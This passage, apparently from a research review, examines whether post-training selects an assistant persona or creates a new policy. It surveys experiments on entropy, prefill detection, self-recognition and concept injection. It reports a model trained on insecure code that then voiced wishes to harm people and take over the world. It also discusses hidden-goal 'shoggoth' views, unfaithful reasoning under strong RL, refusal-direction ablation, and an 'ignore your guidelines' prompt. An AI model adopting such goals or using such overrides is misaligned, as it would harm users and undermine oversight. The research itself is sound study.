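Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer a partial replacement in *RL's Razor*. They compared RL with SFT on new tasks and found that, of the many solutions that would work, RL tends to reach the one closest in KL to the starting model, even though the objective doesn't reward closeness. SFT can end up arbitrarily far away. It makes sense that RL stays close, because it can only reinforce replies that the model already sometimes writes. But a policy can be close to the starting model without matching any character in it. For example, the café optimum, with 90% tea and 75% British spelling, is as close to the starting model as a policy with that much tea can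 get.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model offers an explanation of how a language model behaves in new situations, which the formula does not. They accept the simulator view of base models and add that post-training refines the language model's representation of one character, the assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the reply it contains, and expect the assistant to become more like that character in all situations.

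Their best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests. The model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Nobody had trained it to do this, and the two behaviors have little in common except that a malicious person might do both. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the effect disappeared. A helpful assistant would write insecure code on request, so doing so isn't evidence of malice.

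Marks and colleagues describe an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the assistant from less assistant-like characters. The axis also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from early stages of pretraining and used them to steer the post-trained model. It concludes that post-training elicits personas instead of installing them. The experiment shows that trait representations from pretraining survive post-training. But post-training could also build a new policy from those traits, so this evidence favors selection less clearly than the insecure code does. Marks and colleagues add that the representations a model keeps from pretraining may be easier for researchers to find than new ones.

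They call the view that post-training is only conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence. In one test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin will decide its task. Heads means working out a probability with dice, one of the tasks it most prefers, and tails means helping to poison a city's water supply. The user's message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across 50 variants, while the base model gave each side about 50%. Prediction alone gives no reason to favor the side the assistant would like. Researchers have also found some internal features that exist only in post-trained models, though in one study these were fewer than 1% of the total.

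Marks and colleagues set out several views of what might be going on behind the assistant:

- On the "operating system" view, the simulator view remains true after post-training, and any goals belong to the characters.
- On the "shoggoth" view, which takes its name from an alien monster, the network has goals of its own and plays the assistant to serve them.
- The "actor" view puts another human-like persona behind the assistant.
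- On the "narrative" view, the network is writing a story in which the assistant may change in ways it doesn't intend.
- On the "router" view, post-training creates a new mechanism that decides which persona to show.

On the router view, training selects characters and creates a policy at once. In one example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could play Alice and have her lie, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know about them. But the rule for when to switch belongs to neither character, so it would be the network's own policy, though a very simple one.

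In the *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure how complete the explanation is and whether it will stay true as training changes.

### Training as creation

People who think that post-training creates a policy point out that it treats the assistant's words differently from those of other speakers. With the usual loss mask, SFT trains the model to predict only the assistant's words. DPO and RL compare or score only the assistant's replies, and may do so based on what the replies achieve. If the reward is for code that passes its tests, it doesn't matter whether any programmer in the corpus would have written it that way. Under RL, unlike in pretraining, the model also continues text that it wrote itself, so it might earn more reward if it recognized its own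 words and planned around them.

G. and Lindsey turned this into a hypothesis, which they call a shift from simulation to *enaction*. A simulating model treats a character as separate from itself and predicts what the character will say. An enacting model treats its own internal states as the cause of the character's next words, and those words as actions that affect what it will read next. If post-training has this effect, a model should be able to distinguish its own text from text someone else has written into its reply. It should also choose its tokens less randomly when it is enacting, since random choices would disrupt what it was going to do, and it should settle on an answer early even when several would be equally good.

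This is only a hypothesis about why such behavior would appear. G. and Lindsey found signs of the behavior, but they also found that SFT and DPO on text from other sources are enough to produce some of those signs. This is a problem for the part of the argument that relies on the model acting on its own output, but less of a problem for the part that relies on training only the assistant.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, gives a different argument in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, which responds to an exchange on Twitter. The philosopher David Chalmers had claimed that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than role-playing it. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote both the persona selection model and the paper on enaction, asked what the model is doing when it fills in John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript, such as "I was born in 1917," and why the assistant should be any different if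 the model is only role-playing Kennedy.

Kulveit argues that the assistant character fits the model's actual situation and a simulated Kennedy does not. A simulated Kennedy who tries to phone his wife or sign a check, as the real one could, will find that nothing happens. He might also notice that he is fluent in every common programming language. The assistant expects to deal with users, Python interpreters and memory files, and it usually does. So a model that gathers evidence about what it is should come to favor the assistant as a description of itself.

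Kulveit grants that developers make up part of the character. Before Anthropic chose the name Claude, for example, a model could not have discovered it. But current base models are trained on a lot of text about how language models work and what people use them for. RL also lets a model act and observe the results, even if only in programming exercises, and the model may have some ability to observe its own states. All of these should make its self-model more accurate. He expects that if developers told a model it was Kennedy and then gave it a lot of RL on coding, they would struggle to produce a system that still modelled itself as a president in the 1960s.

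One commenter objected that the argument confuses the network with the character. A well-informed network could accurately represent that it can write many characters and that its developers have tuned it toward one of them, without representing itself as the assistant. If the character were a sensible Kennedy who found himself in front of a Python interpreter, he would conclude that something strange was going on, and the network could predict his confusion.

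The objection limits Kulveit's argument but doesn't defeat it. The assistant describes the system better than Kennedy does, and a model that learns from its surroundings has reason to learn this. But an accurate description of itself doesn't give a model a way of choosing. A model could have a fully accurate description of itself and still have learned all its choices by imitation. If it used that description to forecast its choices, the forecasts would be theory-driven. The argument is therefore more relevant to recognition than to reuse.

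### Where the predictions differ

Under both hypotheses, the trained model can have a default policy. For example, it might order tea 90% of the time in its standard role and still be able to order it 20% of the time when a prompt asks it to write as author B. The hypotheses differ on what else accompanies this policy.

If training selects a character, habits that nobody rewarded should appear in the combinations found in people and fictional characters. If it creates a policy, the model should also develop habits that no writer in the corpus had. The insecure-code experiments strongly support selection. The best evidence for creation comes from RL on hard problems. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum essay, allows that weak RL may do little more than choose among personas. Under strong RL, however, the reasoning that a model writes out before answering can become harder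 to read and less faithful to how it reaches its answer, which we wouldn't expect if the model were only becoming more like someone in its training data.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* suggests that in such cases RL might be building a simple search, in which the model writes an answer, writes "wait", tries a different answer, and picks the best one. This doesn't require a personality, but the essay shows how personality can still affect the choice, using the example of a robot that is making coffee and has a baby in its path. A friendly assistant won't think of kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea when it compares the options. RL may thus create the search while the selected character supplies the standards for judging the options. A decision procedure needs both, so neither hypothesis would be complete in this case.

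Marks and colleagues reply that developers greatly scaled up post-training during 2025, and that the persona selection model didn't seem to get worse at predicting how assistants behave. They describe this as an impression, not a measurement, and agree that much more RL could produce goals that belong to no persona.

The hypotheses also differ over whether the assistant has a special status in the network. On a strict selection view, it is just the most probable character, and its preferences should matter only when it is speaking. The coin-flip result goes against this, because the model was continuing the user's message. Defenders of selection can reply that the assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. That is possible, but the same reply would explain away almost any sign of special status, which makes their view harder to test. The behavior of post-trained models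 outside conversations is better evidence for selection. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it didn't write a poem but continued the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model might. Whatever policy it had learned in post-training was mostly confined to the assistant's role.

Finally, Kulveit expects the assistant and a simulated Kennedy to differ most clearly in how accurately the model can predict them. If the assistant's choices are the model's own, the model should predict them better than Kennedy's, including quirks that no text has mentioned. If the assistant is one character among others, the model should work out its choices the same way it works out anyone else's. Better predictions of the assistant wouldn't be enough to refute the view that post-training selects a character, because post-training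 also gives the model far more examples of the assistant than it saw of Kennedy. A fairer test would give a second model the same examples of the first model's behavior and compare how well the two models predict that behavior.

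## Do post-trained models treat their own text differently from other text?

A token that a language model sampled looks the same in its input as one that somebody else put there. If post-training has taught the model to treat some of that text as its own, this should affect what it does next. Researchers have measured how confident models are when they continue a text, and have asked models whether they wrote it.

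### Confidence in continuing a text

G. and Lindsey measured confidence by *output entropy*, which describes how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

The sum covers every token w that could come next, and with natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The café model that gives tea 55% and coffee 45% has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If it gave tea 90% and coffee 10%, the entropy would be 0.33 nats, and a model that is certain of the next token has an entropy of zero. Unlike the loss, entropy doesn't depend on which token comes next, so a confident model can have low entropy and still have a high loss when its prediction is wrong.

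When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained open model from Meta, continued its own side of a chat, its median entropy was 0.02 nats, the same as for a choice between two tokens when one has a probability of 99.7%. On web text the median was 1.74 nats, slightly less than for a choice among six equally likely tokens. Much of this difference may have causes other than authorship, because web pages are more varied than chat replies and post-training generally makes models less random when they write as the assistant.

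G. and Lindsey therefore ran a fairer comparison. Five post-trained models answered the same 20 prompts, such as "How do vaccines work?", and each then read all five models' answers in three formats. Each model was more confident on its own answers than on any other model's. If the cause were that one model's prose is easier to continue, all five would have been most confident on that model's answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap.

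G. and Lindsey report that, overall, post-trained models have three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. The gap depends heavily on model size. It was about zero at 2 billion weights and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at 70 billion.

This counts as recognition, but only in a thin sense, because nothing has yet shown that the model represents the text as its own.

The gap also depends on the role. When G. and Lindsey had the model play other characters, its entropy was higher than when it spoke as the default assistant. We would expect this if the model has a default policy. But entropy measures only how firmly a model chooses, and post-training gives the model far more practice at being the assistant than at playing other characters. With that much practice, it might play any character just as confidently.

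### How unsurprising text raises confidence

G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to *surprise*. A token's surprise, S, is its negative log probability, which pretraining averages to get the loss. A model's own text usually has low surprise under that model. When the model samples a token from its own probabilities, the token's expected surprise is exactly the entropy H.

To find out how surprise affects confidence, they fixed an input, measured H, added a single token, and measured the new entropy H′. They repeated this with twenty different tokens per input, ranging from the most likely to much less likely ones. Nothing else in the input changed, so any change in entropy was due to the added token. The results fitted a straight line:

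ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

Here ΔH is H′ − H. The fraction on the right is the token's excess surprise, relative to the expected surprise. The model's sensitivity to that excess is a, and β is the relative change in entropy when a token is exactly as surprising as expected.

For example, suppose we use the invented values a = 0.1, β = 0 and H = 0.5 nats. A token with a surprise of 1.5 nats is 1 nat more surprising than expected, which is twice H, so entropy rises by 20%, to 0.6 nats. If β were −0.3, the same token would lower entropy by 10%, to 0.45 nats.

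G. and Lindsey fitted the line to the base model reading web text, the post-trained model reading web text, and the post-trained model at the start of a chat reply. The sensitivity a was similar in all three cases, so the model probably acquired it in pretraining. The intercept β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat, where the model became more confident even when the token was no less surprising than expected. Post-training seems to have added this tendency. However, the chat measurements all come from the start of a reply, and the first word may narrow down the rest more than later words do.

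They also found directions in the model's internal activity that track how surprising the latest token is. Pushing the activity along these directions (*steering*) raised or lowered the output entropy accordingly. Other directions track the entropy itself, but steering along those across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat. The model's confidence therefore depends on how surprising its input is, and hardly at all on its internal estimate of that confidence.

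### Settling on a topic

A model could also be confident because it has already decided what to talk about. G. and Lindsey wrote eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 replies to each from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and from its base model. For all eight prompts, the post-trained model repeated its most common topic more often than the base model did and covered fewer topics.

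This is more direct evidence about the default policy than the entropy gap is. Many foods would satisfy the request, and no prompt names a character whose tastes could determine the answer, yet the post-trained model keeps giving much the same one. The base model's answers vary more, as we would expect from a predictor with no information identifying the writer.

A narrow set of choices doesn't show *when* the model chooses. In 20 questions, a chatbot talked as if it had an object in mind before it had settled on one. So G. and Lindsey tried to interfere with the choice. They paired each open prompt with a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They took the first few words of the model's own answer to the specific prompt, here "Haggis is", placed them at the start of its reply to the open prompt, and let it continue.

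In every domain, the post-trained model's entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher than when the same words followed the request for haggis. The base model's entropy was lower, perhaps because the opening narrowed down what the text could be about.

The model had written the inserted words itself, so its entropy rose because they didn't fit this conversation. G. and Lindsey conclude that the model had already committed to another topic and that the insertion disrupted its plan. But "haggis" is also a surprising word after a request to think of a food, and surprise raises entropy with or without a plan. The higher entropy persisted long after the opening, which somewhat favors a disrupted plan, although a model that keeps a running record of surprise could show the same persistence.

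### Detecting inserted text

A *prefill* is text that someone places at the start of a model's reply. G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct there was a 50% chance that researchers had prefilled its answer to a question, and asked it to judge, after answering, whether they had. It could often tell, and an intervention on its memory of the conversation suggested how it did so.

As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for the user's message with those from the paired prompt. If the model had freely chosen a food and the replacement came from the haggis prompt, the model could wrongly report a prefill. They produced such false reports in all eight domains, though not at every point in the reply where they tried the replacement.

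The reverse also worked. In the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When its stored results came from the prompt that matched the inserted topic, that probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The replacement changed the verdict even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just as the model began to examine the answer. So the model apparently makes the comparison only when it has to report on it. G. and Lindsey then split the effect of the replacement into the part that lay along the surprise and entropy directions and the part that didn't. The part along those directions left the verdict unchanged, while the other part reproduced the replacement's whole effect on the verdict. A model's confidence and its verdict on a prefill therefore seem to depend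 on different mechanisms.

G. and Lindsey interpret the stored results as containing the model's intention, but a simpler possibility is that they contain the question. After the replacement, they would in effect contain a request to describe haggis, so an answer about pizza would look wrong whatever the model had intended. This doesn't fully explain the original detections, because haggis is a good answer to the open prompt, although "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to begin one. An earlier paper by Lindsey, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), supports G. and Lindsey's interpretation. It reports that models can distinguish intended from unintended outputs by checking the text against their own earlier internal activity.

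Newer models can detect prefills too. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games. The researchers kept the questions that a model always answered the same way, then inserted text that argued for the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was inserted, and never flagged an untouched conversation. With the most helpful prompting they tried, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

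But Wang and colleagues also found that models relied on superficial clues. Testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some transcripts by another model, GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags when explaining its verdicts, and removing them changed how often it classified the text as not its own. Claude Opus 4.6 classified nearly every transcript of a coding task as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had written. A model that reacts to tags or an unfamiliar style can correctly identify text as foreign even if it has no information about what its own text is like.

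### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

A harder test is to show a model a text from outside the conversation and ask whether the model wrote it. The model then has no stored plan to consult. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) calls this ability *self-recognition*, and explicitly avoids claiming that a model with it has any notion of itself. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether models have self-recognition even in this modest sense.

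Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, compared a small chat model with its base model. They showed each model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. They then counted how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human's version, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

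| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN news summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| BBC news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of documents | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model's results were statistically significant on all but the Wikipedia texts. The base model was never distinguishable from chance.

The chat model may need only familiarity with how people or assistants write to do the task, without recognizing anything specific to itself. In another version of the task, the model saw two texts and had to pick its own. It used length as a clue, since its texts were usually longer. After Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed the texts to equal lengths, the model could still distinguish its writing from a human's, but it lost most or all of its ability to distinguish it from other chat models' writing. They also asked a more capable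 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which text in such pairs came from an AI. Claude did better than the Llama model on one of the four datasets, about as well on two, and worse on one.

Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction inside the chat model that controlled whether it claimed to have written a text. Steering one way made it claim almost any text, including a news report on election lawsuits, and steering the other way made it deny authorship. When they removed the direction, the model's claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, while unpleasant or technical texts had the opposite effect. The base model's activity along this direction was also higher for model-written text, but this activity correlated with the answer only in the chat model. Post-training may have done little more than connect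 an existing sensitivity to style with the answer "I wrote it".

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could identify their own text when recognizing an AI's style wouldn't help. Ten models from several developers each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then judged whether it had written each of the texts. The models averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no". When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

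The 90% baseline is a little too strict. A model that claimed 30% of its own texts and 15% of other models' texts would have some ability to recognize itself, but its accuracy would be only 79.5%. The naming task avoids this problem, and there the models did no better than chance. They seem to have been strongly biased toward GPT and Claude models. On the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named one of these, though these models had written only 40% of the texts, and just four of the ten models ever named themselves. Their written reasoning often associated good writing with these families. GPT-5 sometimes rejected its own name because it thought no such model existed yet.

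Bai and colleagues conclude that current models lack reliable self-recognition, but they allow that developers may have trained commercial models to suppress it. One case gives this some support: GPT-5's reasoning leaned towards "no" on the ground that claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. A model might have useful information about its own text and still follow a cautious rule when asked about it.

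Perceived quality had a similar influence in the earlier study *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024). Models wrote "security questions", answered them, and then tried to pick out their own answers. Some exceeded 90% accuracy on particular questions, but no question worked well for more than five models. Claude Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only 30% of the time. We would expect this if both were choosing the better answer.

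Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what researchers ask models to compare. Post-trained models can often tell their own writing from a human's, but are much worse at telling it from another assistant's. G. and Lindsey found the entropy gap between post-trained models reading answers to the same prompts, so it reflects a finer difference than the one between human and assistant writing. A model's continuations can therefore depend on a difference that the model cannot report.

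### One network, many authors

The assistant persona also seems to have a special place in authorship judgments. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. As the default assistant, the model gave a probability of about 0.85 or higher for its own summaries and similar probabilities for its base model's. It judged that it had not written the human summaries. It judged the same of most summaries it had written as a pirate, giving them a probability of 0.05, but gave a probability of 0.89 for those it had written as a librarian.

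A single network wrote texts as each of 22 characters, then judged whether it had written them while playing each character. Each character's text was claimed most often by that character. Since the same network wrote all the texts, its judgments depend on the role it is playing and don't identify which network did the writing, as the simulator view would predict.

Other results fit that view less well. For characters very unlike the assistant, G. could best predict the verdicts by comparing the model's entropy on a text when it was playing the character with its entropy on the same text as the assistant. A character tended to claim a text as its own if it found the text easier to continue than the assistant did. G. also tried 22 other characters in place of the assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the assistant was among the three best points of comparison. There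 would be no obvious reason for this if the assistant were merely the most probable character.

These are correlations in one model, and G. regards the explanation for them as speculative. He suggests that prompts create characters as departures from the assistant, so the assistant is the one alternative always available for comparison. On this account, the assistant is the network's starting point for other characters, as a default policy would be. However, the experiment concerns how the model judges text, not how it makes choices.

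### Does any of this require a representation of the self?

The entropy gap could arise even if the model doesn't represent who wrote the text. Post-training makes a model confident about the next token when it writes as the assistant, so the tokens it samples are unsurprising to it. Those tokens make it more confident about the next one, which is then unsurprising too. Another model's answer contains more words that this model wouldn't have chosen, and each of them interrupts this cycle.

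A base model can enter the same loop. When G. and Lindsey sampled from Llama's base model in a way that favored its most likely tokens, the model's entropy fell as the text went on, but with ordinary sampling it stayed about the same. They suggest that such a loop could explain why SFT and DPO on text from other sources are enough to produce some of the gap. They don't claim to know how a model recognizes its own text, but they suspect that it combines several clues, including style, character and earlier intentions.

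Research on models as judges has produced a similar explanation for why they tend to rate their own answers too highly. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most judges prefer texts with low *perplexity*, a measure of average surprise, whether or not they wrote them. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some bias remained among the least surprising texts. It was clear on a coding test but barely detectable on a medical one. The bias was also stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own, so surprise probably isn't the whole explanation.

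Surprise explains explicit claims of authorship even less well. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has very low entropy on famous passages, such as from the Declaration of Independence, because it has memorized them, but G. found that it readily denies writing them. Perplexity would have been a useful clue for the smaller Llama model, but Ackerman and Panickssery found that it correlated little with the model's verdicts. Perplexity also isn't always a useful clue, since *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that human news summaries tended to be less surprising to Ministral-3-8B-Instruct than its own.

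The separation isn't complete. When G. steered the 70B model along an entropy direction, it claimed to have written nearly every summary at one extreme and almost none at the other, regardless of who had written them. The effect came mainly from steering the tokens before the summary, so the direction may represent a general expectation about the conversation rather than an assessment of the text. Still, the result means that G. and Lindsey's finding of separate mechanisms applies to prefill detection and may not extend to all judgments of authorship.

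Ruling out the surprise account wouldn't by itself show that a model represents itself. A model can deny writing the Declaration of Independence because it has learned who wrote it. G. found that the 70B model also recognizes famous human authors from short excerpts, and that this ability shares several features with its recognition of itself. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that models identify authors more accurately when they rate those authors as familiar. So a model could recognize the assistant as just another familiar author, using what Stich and Nichols would call a theory of how the assistant writes.

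The deflationary account is currently the better explanation of the entropy gap, because it relies on a mechanism that G. and Lindsey demonstrated. The negative β in chat shows that this mechanism is incomplete, but greater confidence in the assistant role could also explain the negative β. A better test would compare a model's own answers with another model's answers that are equally unsurprising to the first model. If the entropy gap remained, surprise could not explain it.

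The entropy gap is also different from the cure for self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. A model could guess "Maxwell" and then become more certain of everything it writes about Maxwell. It would have low entropy on its own text but would still be treating its guess as evidence.

None of these experiments tests reuse, because none of them has a model predict a choice. Prefill detection comes closest if G. and Lindsey are right that the model consults what it had planned to say. But that plan comes from a decision about the prompt the model actually received. To simulate, the model would have to run the same decision-making on a prompt it has only been asked to imagine.

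## Is reinforcement learning the stage that makes the difference?

Most experiments so far compared a base model with a finished assistant, so they don't show which stage of post-training caused the difference. RL is the obvious candidate because its rewards depend on replies the model wrote itself. If a model comes to treat words as its own by producing them and dealing with the results, it should learn this during RL and not earlier.

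Researchers can check whether RL makes the difference by using open models whose developers publish a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage of training. OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has checkpoints of the base model and of the model after SFT, after DPO, and after RL with verifiable rewards, such as the result of a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

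### The entropy gap at each stage

G. and Lindsey repeated their entropy comparison with the four checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B. Each checkpoint read its own and other models' answers to the 20 prompts, presented as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and as plain text without chat formatting. The base model was about equally confident on its own answers and on other models' answers. After SFT, the model was more confident on its own answers in the assistant's turn but less confident on them in the other two formats. After DPO, it was more confident on its own answers in all three formats. RL widened this gap modestly in every format, with the largest increases outside the assistant's turn.

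The effect therefore existed before RL began. G. and Lindsey find this surprising because they consider SFT and DPO off-policy methods, which give the model no obvious reason to distinguish its own text.

Their explanations are tentative. Practice at writing the assistant's turn could start the loop between unsurprising text and confidence, and it may matter that developers choose replies for their quality or results. They also suggest that DPO may spread the effect to other formats because it makes the replies people prefer more likely, whether or not those replies are accurate predictions.

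The loop fits the SFT result well, since SFT gives the model practice only in the assistant's turn and the gap appears only there. But it doesn't explain why the SFT model was less confident on its own text outside that turn.

The effect of RL is also hard to interpret. If RL taught the model to recognize when it is acting, we would expect the largest change in the assistant's turn. The change there was smaller, although entropy may have had less room to fall. Each checkpoint was also tested on answers it had written itself, so both the model and the text changed from stage to stage. The comparison of five finished models checked whether one model's text was easier to continue, but this comparison did not, so some of the widening could have come from RL making the model's answers more predictable to any model.

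### Noticing an injected concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey introduced a different kind of experiment, *concept injection*, which tests whether a model can report a change researchers have made to its internal activity. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it to compare training stages.

To inject the concept "bread", researchers recorded a model's activity on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity on the same prompt with 100 unrelated words in place of "bread". They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activity while the model answered a new prompt. This prompt explained that researchers would inject a thought on half the trials, and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" A model that often says yes will catch many injections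 by luck, so the score that matters is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Naming the concept is weaker evidence that the model noticed the injection, because pushing its activity toward bread can make it write "bread" even if it hasn't noticed anything.

The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. The post-trained version reported one on about 38% of trials with an injection, at the strength that worked best, and on none of the trials without one. Post-training hardly changed how often the model reported real injections, but it eliminated the false alarms. General caution can't explain this, because it would have lowered both rates.

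The base model's answers are what the simulator view predicts. In a text where a scientist asks an AI whether it senses a planted thought, "yes" and "no" are both plausible continuations, and "yes" makes a better story. The post-trained Gemma model behaved similarly in some settings outside its usual role. It began to make up injected thoughts when the researchers addressed the question to a character called Bob or placed it in a story, though it still detected some injections without false alarms when they removed the chat formatting or reversed the roles.

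Macar and colleagues then tested the checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. The base and SFT checkpoints both raised many false alarms, and the SFT checkpoint reported an injection less often when there was one than when there was none. The ability appeared before RL, at the DPO checkpoint, which was the first to detect injections with almost no false alarms. Its detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 9.8 percentage points.

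To find out which part of DPO was responsible, the researchers trained the SFT checkpoint further in several ways, using the same 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

| Further training of the SFT checkpoint | Detection rate minus false alarm rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| SFT on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred replies, with a KL penalty | −15.6 |
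| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO with half the pairs swapped at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with every pair reversed | −21.8 |

The same preferred replies helped only when the model learned to favor them over worse ones. The ability disappeared when the preferred and worse replies were randomly swapped, which kept the comparison between two replies but removed any consistent preference. The subject of the replies mattered much less. Training on mathematics alone gave +7.8, and leaving out any single subject still gave at least +8.3. DPO on the base model without SFT gave +8.4. So a model can acquire this ability from a fixed collection of replies, without learning from its own current samples or from examples about introspection.

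DPO may not be the whole explanation in other models. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to Gemma's base model, the best result was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's post-trained version. They think Google's recipe includes stages or data they couldn't reproduce. RL could account for some of the difference, but so could the small scale of their training run.

### What refusal training hides

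Post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which can conceal an ability to detect injected concepts. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and controls whether the model refuses. At a weaker injection strength, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model both detected the concept and named it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Detection also improved in four other models, though by very different amounts.

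If training can hide this ability in finished models, a base model might also have it without showing it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) showed how easily a test can miss such an ability. They injected concepts into a post-trained Qwen model while it processed an earlier exchange, stopped the injection, and then asked the model about it. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier internal states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Information about the injection was clearly present in the network's later layers but faded just before the output.

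Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't test base models. The best evidence that Gemma's base model really lacks the ability comes from studies of the model's internals. Macar and colleagues found that an injection suppresses features that favor answering "no" in the post-trained model, but this pattern was much weaker in the base model. They also found one layer that contributed most to detection in the post-trained model, and no such layer in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to have built at least part of the mechanism.

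It may have built a general detector of unusual internal activity, which would be enough to pass the test. I would count what it detects as information about the model's own state, but not as recognition of something the model produced, since the researchers injected the activity. The test also involves no choice that the model could predict by reusing a default policy.

### Self-reference before post-training

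Base and post-trained models differ less clearly in how they talk about themselves. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight base models with their post-trained versions, using prompts such as "Describe what is happening computationally as you generate this response." Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how strongly it referred to its writer. The base models averaged 0.72, and the post-trained models averaged 1.90 with chat formatting. Without that formatting, the post-trained models averaged only 1.27, so it accounts for about half of the difference. All of the models scored close to zero on factual questions, such as those about combustion engines.

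Base models can also report some facts about their own circumstances. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark by Laine and colleagues that Maczan cites, they scored better than chance, and post-trained models scored noticeably higher.

Neither result requires a base model to recognize itself, since a prompt about generating a response already implies that an AI will answer. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tracked first-person talk as an AI through the training of an OLMo 2 model with about 1 billion weights. This talk was absent after 1 billion tokens of pretraining and present by 147 billion, but then stopped increasing, although pretraining continued to 4 trillion. The base model had mostly learned to write about machines that describe themselves. Across the base checkpoints, 74% of the first-person AI talk came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. When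 the prompt was just a question, the model spoke as an AI only 0.8% of the time.

SFT then made speaking as an AI the default because its examples use that voice far more often than pretraining text does. The phrase "As an AI language model" occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the SFT examples, compared with about 0.28 times per billion in a collection close to the model's pretraining text. DPO later suppressed many of the model's claims to have an inner life.

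Even after all this training, including RL, the model had no stable account of itself. It answered no 23 times out of 25 when asked whether it was conscious, but yes 19 times out of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life 24 times out of 25, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning. Larger models may be more consistent, but this model's use of "I" to mean an AI was a habit of the assistant role and depended heavily on the prompt.

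### Differences between finished models

If the kind of post-training matters, models from different developers should differ in how well they know themselves. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested 17 models with games that don't rely on what models say about themselves. In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that can work out what it would have said can avoid repeating it. As a control, Ackerman also told models that their answer had been lost.

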